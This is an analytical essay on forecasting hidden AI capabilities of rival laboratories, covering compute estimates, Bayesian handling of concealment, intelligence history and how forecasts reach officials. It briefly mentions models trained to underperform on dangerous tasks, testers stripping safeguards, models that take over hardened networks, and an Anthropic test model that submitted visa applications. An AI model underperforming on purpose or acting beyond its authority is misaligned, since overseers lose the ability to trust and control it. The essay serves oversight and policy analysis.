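1. Collect the inputs that outsiders can observe, mainly chips, electricity, hiring, spending and published models.
2. Work out the range of capabilities those inputs could support.
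3. Adjust for concealment and deception, which includes deciding what to conclude if nobody has seen any sign of the capability.

### From a data centre to a range

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), some inputs to AI are easy to track because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they may leave no formal records, and states may refuse to let rivals inspect military sites. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. A forecaster should keep a list of those researchers and watch for several of them stopping publication at once.

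Suppose satellite photographs of a rival's data centre suggest that it draws 100 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough for about 70,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) would use

70,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 operations.

The laboratory might give only a quarter of its chips to the main run, or it might use all of them plus another 50% that it smuggled to another site. The estimate then ranges from 0.6 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^26, a factor of six.

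Next the forecaster has to estimate what capability the rival's computing could produce. Suppose a year ago an American company used 10^27 operations to train a model that can take over a hardened network. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, the rival would now need 3.3 × 10^26 operations, which it has only if its computing is near the top of the estimated range. At the fast rate, it would need 1.7 × 10^25, and even the bottom of the range is several times that.

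So the uncertainty about training methods is a factor of 20, compared with a factor of six for the chips. Another satellite photograph would probably help less than learning how efficiently the rival trains its models. The rival's published models are good evidence of this efficiency, especially if the rival reveals how much computing was used to train them. They also set a minimum for the rival's capability, since a laboratory can do at least what its released models can do.

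A rival laboratory's inputs show what it could build, but it may have used them for something else. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the inputs are sufficient for the capability, and a 40% chance that, if they are, the laboratory has used them successfully to develop it, the estimated chance that the laboratory has the capability is 20%.

### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose analysts then look for signs of the capability, such as unusual break-ins or intercepted boasts, and find nothing. If they had a 60% chance of seeing signs if the capability exists, and a 5% chance of seeing something misleading if it doesn't, the estimate should fall from 20% to

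(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 9.5%.

If the owner hides the capability well enough that the chance of seeing signs is 15%, seeing none lowers the estimate only to 18%. Good hiding also makes a positive sign less convincing, because real signs become rarer while misleading ones stay as common as before. An owner may also bluff by planting signs of a capability it lacks. In the table, bluffing is assumed to raise the chance of misleading signs from 5% to 30%.

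| Starting from 20% | Owner hides badly | Owner hides well | Owner hides badly and would bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts see nothing | 9.5% | 18% | 12.5% |
| Analysts see signs | 75% | 43% | 33% |

The absence of signs never raises the estimate in these cases. It could do so only if signs were less likely to appear when the capability exists than when it doesn't, which Team B missed when it judged Soviet forces. But if a laboratory that used to publish its hacking research suddenly stops, a forecaster should count that visible change as a sign.

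Repeated searches that find nothing are weaker evidence than they seem, because an owner who hides a capability well from one search will probably hide it well from the next. Suppose a forecaster thinks the owner is equally likely to hide it well or badly. After four searches find nothing, the forecaster should put the probability that the capability exists at about 8%. Someone who assumed that each search had an independent 60% chance of success would put it below 1%.

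It is easy to overrate one's own chance of seeing signs. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of how three countries' intelligence agencies judged foreign nuclear programmes, quotes a British assessment from 1969 that promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground one. India exploded a device in May 1974 and the warning never came. (The assessment had added that India could probably conceal preparations for a mere demonstration for some time.)

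A government could measure its chance of noticing a hidden capability by practicing on a company that cooperates. Analysts would use only outside evidence to guess what the company's unreleased models can do, and someone with access would check the guesses. If the analysts noticed six out of ten new capabilities, 60% would be a reasonable upper limit on the chance of noticing one in a hostile state, which would hide its work more carefully.

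### The record on secret weapons programmes

*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a paper that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, covers 16 of the 25 states believed to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right. The main causes related to policy, but culture and organisation also contributed significantly.

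Other studies are more favorable to intelligence agencies. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Almost 80% of the assessments Miller could test were correct, and accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s as the agencies learned from their failures. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* found that agencies judging India and Argentina didn't habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race, and that more information about intentions didn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

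The studies probably differ partly because they counted different things. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, so an agency can be right about most countries by saying they aren't trying. If it gets all 90 easy cases right but only three of ten hard ones, it is right 93% of the time and still unreliable about the countries that matter. *Misunderestimation* looked at the hard cases, which are closer to the problem of a secretive AI laboratory. Expecting an arms race also made agencies exaggerate, and the same may happen with AI because many officials see it as a race.

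**The first Soviet atomic test**, in August 1949, came sooner than the United States expected. American agencies had put the most probable date at 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never succeed. The CIA repeated the 1953 date in a memo three weeks after the test, before it knew the test had happened. Groves had assumed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, and analysts didn't know how much its spies had stolen. The historian Vince Houghton blames organisation, according to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*. Groves had tightly controlled the successful effort to track Germany's bomb programme, but nobody had the same control over the later effort to track the Soviet one.

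The "missile gap" came from an American overestimate of Soviet missiles. In 1958 analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. By September 1961, with help from satellite photographs, they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably about four. While Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, the analysts had worked out how many Soviet factories could make and assumed they were making that many, which is how estimates from inputs usually fail.

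A CIA history of these estimates explains that analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean spending more on defence than necessary. They rarely considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) adds that the analysts routinely projected their own preferences onto Soviet leaders.

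American agencies also overestimated **Iraq in 2002**. They judged that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The agencies had previously underestimated Iraq, which inspectors found after the 1991 war to be much closer to a bomb than anyone had thought. So this time analysts took missing evidence as proof of good hiding. Iraq was bluffing as well as hiding, since it was deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that Montgomery sees Iraq as part of a decades-old pattern that can lead to rash decisions.

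Since the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a team can't fix its own by always raising or lowering them. But it can keep the worst case separate from the forecast. If the likely number of missiles is 50, an official may reasonably prepare for 500, but the team shouldn't present 500 as its forecast.

### Why a model is easier to hide than a bomb

A nuclear programme needs uranium and large industrial plants, and a test in the atmosphere scatters fallout. An American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test, in 1949, within a week. Training a frontier model also takes a large site, with perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that the finished model can run on just a few. A state that steals a model can therefore use it without building anything that would show up in satellite images.

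Copying a model is also quick. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which someone could send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. A stolen model is ready to use, whereas stolen bomb designs saved the Soviet Union time but still left it to produce the plutonium. If a state says it has deleted a dangerous model, rivals may be unable to check whether it kept copies.

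An estimate based on inputs therefore needs an allowance for theft. If the inputs give a 20% chance that a rival has a capability, and there is an independent 10% chance that it has stolen a model with that capability, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The size of that allowance is very uncertain. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

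Most AI laboratories sell access to their models or give them away, so outsiders can test them. This gives forecasters an advantage over the agencies in Miller's study, which had no such access to Soviet warheads. But those agencies had years to learn from their mistakes, while an estimate of an AI laboratory's capabilities can be out of date in months.

### Testing Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Those models are now old, and the administration has since asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public depends more on private testers.

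AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave a score of 55 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi. This is strong evidence that Moonshot's model was close to those American companies were selling that month. It is weaker evidence of how well the model can hack, because the score combines results from many kinds of test. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by early November. A government that has the weights can run the model on its own cyber range without Moonshot knowing what it tested.

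A developer could hold back its best model or train the public version to do badly on dangerous tasks. Testers should therefore treat the public version's score as a minimum, and try removing the model's safeguards and retraining it.

Officials also need to compare internal models with internal models, and released models with released ones. Suppose China's best released model matches one that an American company released four months ago, and American companies' internal models are six months ahead of their released ones. Comparing the internal American model with the released Chinese one gives a lead of ten months. But the Chinese laboratory has internal models too. If they are between one and six months ahead of its releases, the American lead in internal models is between four and nine months.

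### Estimating an American company's unreleased models

American companies are easier to study because many of them sell shares to the public and so must file regular financial reports. Investors can sue if those reports mislead them, which makes the reports more reliable than press releases. The reports may show how much computing a company has agreed to buy, which roughly limits the size of its next training runs. The same method works for some Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold shares in Hong Kong.

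Revenue is an indirect sign of capability, though. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up even when no company's growth does, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic ten times. If one company earns $90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third.

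Companies' figures about their own work are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that now run code and take on hours of work, and the company has reported large increases in the amount of code it produces. Kwa and readers of his analysis discuss what such an increase implies. If half of an engineer's time goes to work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up, even instant coding could only double output. A larger increase must mean that engineers have changed how they work or are writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, and that extra code may do little for research.

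People who agree on how much faster staff are working still disagree about how much that speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold if staff were four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough, and interprets another group's model as implying about eightfold. An outsider who learned the exact productivity figure would therefore still be unsure how much progress had sped up. Sarma and colleagues are right to call outsiders' guesses about how far AI has automated research "far less reliable" than monitoring inside the companies.

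### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and saw data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

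The main evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster comes from its version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

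METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes the conclusion easier to trust.

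Forecasts based on inputs can miss an acceleration like this one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, so a forecaster who tracked only Anthropic's chips would have expected slower progress. Released models were also a poor guide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that someone who saw only public models could have argued for a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

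Anthropic's public statements were accurate but left out some of what the company knew. In August it acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A forecaster should read a phrase like "not yet" as a hint that the number is close to the threshold.

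A model can cross a threshold unnoticed in this way. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but think those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

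### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. It forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when the company would rather rely only on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

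*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an August forecast that had relied partly on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. METR's report was the largest reason the forecast changed. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is about the same). Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

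They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date was later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several use Anthropic's data or depend on METR's estimate, so they aren't independent confirmations.

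The starting figure could easily be different. The table applies the same calculation to other values that METR's report leaves open.

| Overall speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of what would not surprise METR) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 2 (METR's central guess) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 (high end of what would not surprise METR) | 80% | 2.4 |

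The first two rows are close to what Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, 1.15 to 1.3.

When a measured value is one that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. Suppose METR's result is ten times as likely if the true speed-up from AI is at least 1.7 as if it is lower. Someone who fully trusted the August model should then raise their probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only about 29%. Lifland and colleagues trusted the model less, which seems right, since it was only a few months old in its current form and had never predicted anything like this. They suggest several ways the model may have gone wrong but call that analysis highly preliminary. Mowshowitz thinks the report shouldn't have surprised people so much, because the companies had been saying similar things and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published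 an estimate of at least 1.5.

The update is good evidence that superhuman AI research could arrive in 2027, but weaker evidence for any particular month. It also concerns only one American company, so a forecaster assessing a hidden foreign laboratory has to ask whether that laboratory has built or stolen models good enough to speed up its own research. In the earlier data-centre example, slow progress in methods cut the computing needed to a third in a year. If AI doubled the pace of that progress, the computing needed would fall to a ninth in the same year, or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The rival could then have trained the dangerous model with fewer than half the chips in the satellite photograph.

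## Reporting the forecast and getting it used

Suppose a forecasting team estimates a 30% chance that a foreign laboratory will have a dangerous model by July. The officials who could act on this weren't at the team's meetings, may not be allowed to read the evidence, and have perhaps ten minutes for the subject. What they do will depend partly on how the team words the forecast and partly on whether anyone is responsible for bringing it to them.

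### Words or numbers

In 1951 the CIA's estimates office wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

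Kent later proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases and published them inside the CIA in 1964. US analysts now follow a table of similar definitions in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their work.

| Kent's phrase | Kent's meaning | Phrase in Directive 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
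| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

"Probable" includes 85% in Kent's scale but not in the directive's. Readers also tend to ignore tables that define these phrases. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's phrases on 924 people online in 2019. With no guidance, 32% of readers' interpretations matched the official meaning. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised this to 66%. Putting the table one click away, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, didn't help much.

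Even a reader who knows the table gets less information from a word than from a number. Suppose an electricity company can spend $3 million on extra defences that would prevent a $10 million loss in an attack. The spending pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 30%. "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so the company can't decide from that word alone. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues checked nearly 900,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that rounding them to ranges like the directive's consistently made them less accurate.

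In survey experiments by Friedman and others, national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. This is evidence against the usual objection that a number looks more scientific than it is and will make officials reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. So numbers are safest when they come from forecasters with a measured record. A team should write "30%", and add a verbal phrase for the probability only if the agency's rules require it.

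### Confidence and dissent

Readers can't tell from a probability alone how good the evidence is, so agencies usually add a confidence level, such as "low confidence". Readers easily confuse the two, and under the directive analysts should not put both in one sentence. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is likely but the evidence is thin, or that an attack is not very likely.

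A forecast is more useful when the team also states how far new information could move it. A team might write that its forecast is 20%, but that a report expected in March will probably move it to either 10% or 50%. An official who can wait until March then has a reason to do so. If nothing the team could plausibly learn would move the forecast by more than a few points, waiting would be pointless.

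The team should also record disagreement, because a single number doesn't show it. A median of 60% could come from nine people who all said 60%, or from a group in which two said 30% because they distrusted the main source. In the 2002 American estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau said it didn't find the evidence of a revived nuclear programme convincing, and it was right. But the public version, released that October, left out the names of the agencies that disagreed, dropped the Air Force's dissent about Iraqi drones, and cut phrases such as "we judge" that had marked claims as opinions. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing these caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

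### One forecast for three levels of access

American intelligence agencies often write a less secret summary of a report below a "tearline" so that they can share it without the rest. This also works for forecasts if the summary leaves out the evidence but still states how uncertain the forecast is.

In an invented example, a forecaster is asked, "Before 1 July 2027, will a foreign laboratory have an AI model that can take over a company network while a live security team defends it?" Public information suggests a probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4. An intercepted message has a likelihood ratio of 4, and secret chip purchases have a ratio of 1.5. Together they raise the odds to 6:4, or a probability of 60%.

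| | People in the compartment | Officials with a Secret clearance | Network operators and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 60% | 60% | 55–80% |
| **Evidence** | An engineer wrote that an internal model had nearly succeeded. The laboratory bought chips through a front company. | One source with good access, and signs of growing computing power | Not published |
| **What could change it** | 27% if the message is false; 86% if a second source as good confirms it | 27% if the main source is wrong; 86% if a second source as good confirms it | New information could move it a long way in either direction |
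| **Dissent** | Two of nine forecasters think the engineer was boasting and say 30% | Two of nine doubt the main source and say 30% | Some forecasters put the chance at 20–45% |
| **What readers should do** | Look for a second source | Decide by 1 March whether power companies need round-the-clock monitoring | Watch networks at all hours and practise restoring them from backups |

The public version is vaguer than the others but doesn't contradict them, since 60% is inside its range. An outsider who started at 20% and saw the exact figure could work out that the government's secret evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of 6. From the range, they could tell only that it was between about 5 and 16. The range still reveals that secret evidence exists. If even this is too sensitive, the team can publish the advice without a forecast, or publish ranges on many subjects every quarter so that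 none stands out.

Before releasing a shortened version, the team should give it to someone who hasn't seen the full one and ask what probability they took from it and what they would do. All three versions should also carry the same reference number. Otherwise an official who receives two of them may think two groups reached the same conclusion independently.

### Why analysts ignored their own market

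Even a well-written forecast can go unread. The US agencies' classified prediction market beat analysts' reports in the one published comparison. Yet one person who knew the market well estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports in all the time it ran.

To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022, for half an hour each. The interviewees included regional analysts, military planners, an ambassador and a national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers mainly asked how to get new forecasting schemes past the research stage. They sorted the answers under five explanations they had drawn up beforehand. Each answer could count towards more than one explanation, and on average counted towards 1.8.

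| Obstacle | Interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers can't see what to do with a probability |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Few people knew the market's record |
| Hard to use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time to try it |
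| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrusted a method they couldn't follow |

Some of the bureaucratic complaints were that no agency had the job of bringing new methods of analysis into use across the intelligence community. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Others thought the prediction market threatened people because it gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior one's and left a record of who had been wrong. One interviewee could see why this would worry middle managers.

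The interviewees who described a **lack of interest** made a more serious criticism. One argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true of many choices, but not of the electricity company's, because its threshold is 30%. Another interviewee thought the tools' designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The best response is to ask the official, before anyone forecasts, which decision the forecast will inform and what probability would change that decision. If no probability would, the team should drop the question.

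One former analyst had assumed that the market was for people who were bored and had no real job. More publicity about its record of accuracy might have changed his mind. But another interviewee thought that a few stories of forecasts that changed a senior official's decision would persuade analysts better than any rigorous study of accuracy.

The sample was small and far from random. Samotin and colleagues approached people they knew through forecasting projects or research, and some of those people suggested their own colleagues. All the interviewees already knew about the tools, so they probably liked them more than a typical analyst would. Even with a random sample of 25, a figure of 60% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The differences among the top three obstacles could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those three and the bottom two is much too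 large for chance to explain. The interviewees may also have been mistaken about what had gone wrong.

The figure for transparency is probably too low. People who hardly ever used the forecasts had little reason to complain that they were opaque, as Samotin and colleagues partly acknowledge. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd's forecast in a report, people wanted to know how the method worked, who had taken part, what evidence they had used and how well earlier forecasts had done. One person thought officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. A secret forecast about an AI model will be even harder to follow, so its readers are likely to care more about transparency.

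### What might have saved it

The interviewees' favourite remedy was a "champion", a senior official who asks for the forecasts and preferably controls a budget. One suggested that putting a few forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, would make other offices want to use them too. Finding a champion seems to be the most promising idea because it deals with several obstacles at once. If a cabinet member asks what the forecasters think, analysts have a professional reason to find out. The weakness is that this support may end when the champion leaves.

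A longer-lasting approach would be to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, which 60% of the interviewees supported. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality or come to resent the tool. It may be best to require an explanation only when the gap is large, for instance when an analyst says 20% and the crowd says 60%. Readers most need to know the reason in those cases, and analysts would have fewer explanations to write.

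Of the eighteen interviewees who said what kind of platform they wanted, nine wanted only an unclassified one, three wanted only a classified one, and six wanted both. An unclassified platform can reach more people, including allies, whom every interviewee wanted to include. But the interviewees were thinking of world politics, where most of the evidence is public. For AI, the deciding fact may be a test result inside a company, so using both kinds of platform is the better plan.

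The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, resume the work. In a memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, the federation argues that the earlier tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over ones that mattered for policy. It recommends that a federally funded research centre run a new pilot, that officials help choose the questions, and that the results go into their regular briefings. Officials would also get training in reading probabilities and a simple way to request a forecast, and someone would later review how the forecasts had affected decisions.

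Earlier programmes most needed that last step. An official could write down a provisional decision before seeing the forecast and a final one afterwards. If 50 forecasts change no decisions, the programme is a waste of time, however accurate they are. The proposal is less helpful on secrecy, because it has agencies sharing their estimates with one another but doesn't explain how they could do so when the evidence is compartmented.

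### Warning the public without showing the evidence

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, they expected the advanced hacking abilities of leading models to become widely available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict them. The heads of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were among the signers.

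The statement cited no secret evidence, and public experts had been giving much the same warning for months, so readers can't tell whether the agencies knew something more. A reader might already have thought, from the experts' warnings, that the predicted event had a 50% chance of happening within the year. If the agencies had separate evidence, and were twice as likely to issue the warning if the event was coming than if it wasn't, the reader should move to 67%. If the agencies had only read the same experts, the reader should stay at 50%. The agencies could have let readers know which case was closer to the truth, while revealing very little, by adding a sentence on whether their judgment rested partly on information not available to the public.

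It is also hard to say whether the warning came true. Events since June support the agencies on speed, because by November a commercially released model with its safeguards off could take over a hardened test network. But "months" has no end date, and people could disagree over what counts as widely available. Giving a percentage and a date would have let the agencies build a public record of accuracy, which is what a forecaster who can't show evidence needs most.

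The advice was to get "the basics right", such as by patching systems faster and taking unneeded equipment off the internet. CyberScoop points out that experts have recommended largely the same things for decades. General advice like this is worth following even if the forecast is wrong, and it reveals no secrets. But a company can't work out from it what to do differently this month. December's encryption warning came with much more specific guidance, which was more useful to network operators but also gave outsiders clues to the hidden discovery.

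A government can sometimes publish part of the evidence. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States released troop numbers and satellite photographs, and described Russian plans without explaining how it knew them. Many European officials were sceptical, partly because they remembered Iraq, and President Zelensky complained that the warnings were causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. The warnings were correct. Outsiders could check the troop movements, which gave them some reason to believe the rest. The closest equivalent for AI is a published test result, like the one that accompanied Britain's cyber warning on 1 December.

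A rough calculation can help in deciding how much to publish. Suppose a warning with evidence would prevent $200 million of damage if attacks come, and cost companies $20 million in extra work whether they come or not. It also has a 30% chance of exposing a source whose future reports are worth $100 million, an expected loss of $30 million. If the chance of attacks is p, the warning is worth 200p − 50, in millions of dollars. A warning without evidence has only a 5% chance of exposing the source, but half as many companies act on it, so it is worth 100p − 15.

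| Chance of attacks | Warning with evidence | Warning without evidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$30 million | −$5 million | Stay silent |
| 25% | $0 | $10 million | Warn without evidence |
| 60% | $70 million | $45 million | Warn with evidence |

On these invented figures, silence is best below 15%, and publishing the evidence is best above 35%. A real agency would have to guess most of the inputs. It would also tend to give too much weight to losing a source, which hurts the agency itself, relative to an attack, which hurts other people. Someone outside the agency should therefore review any decision to stay silent.

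Repeated warnings may also lead the public to conclude that an agency exaggerates. If the agency warns whenever the chance of an attack reaches 30%, then seven in ten warnings given at that level will be followed by no attack, sometimes because people acted on the warning. Publishing the 30% each time at least lets people see that the agency predicted three attacks for every ten such warnings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

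On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force on AI, which the administration now officially calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Under its charter, it must plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing overregulation, according to the same report.

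The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks to computer networks and essential services, the risks in biology and other fields where peaceful research can be used to cause harm, and what it calls "model control and accountability". At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.8 during those 120 days, so the report will need forecasts as well as a description of current models.

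Michael will also build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Incidents like this are useful evidence, but they have already happened, so a forecaster would learn more if companies also had to report when an unreleased model first passed certain tests. The task force's leaders have warned that they won't tolerate late reports. This may encourage prompt reporting of incidents, but it could also make companies less willing to volunteer anything else.

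Clayton comes close to the champion that the interviewees wanted. ODNI describes his job as heading the intelligence community and directing its main budget programme, and he has direct access to the president. When Samotin and colleagues asked which part of government should own crowd forecasting, ODNI got the most votes, with ten, and the National Intelligence Council got eight. But the Council and IARPA are both part of ODNI, so ODNI has in effect owned a forecasting market before and let it close. A director who wanted the forecasts would be new, but nothing in the public accounts of the task force's work so far suggests that Clayton has asked for any.

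Riley reports that Clayton has also publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown in AI development and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". A forecast that China is close behind would support that view, while one that American models will soon be too dangerous to release would undermine it. An owner with that view might not suppress the second forecast, but could easily give it less attention. Someone who doesn't work for him, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, should therefore hold the sealed forecasts and the scores.

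The task force is also temporary, and its leaders all have other demanding jobs, so it would do better to put a permanent body in charge of the forecasts than to run them itself. Its February report could recommend a small permanent office in ODNI with its own budget, and could include a few dated probabilities for that office to score. This would need no new law, which fits the task force's approach. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is concentrating on using existing laws to get companies to behave responsibly.

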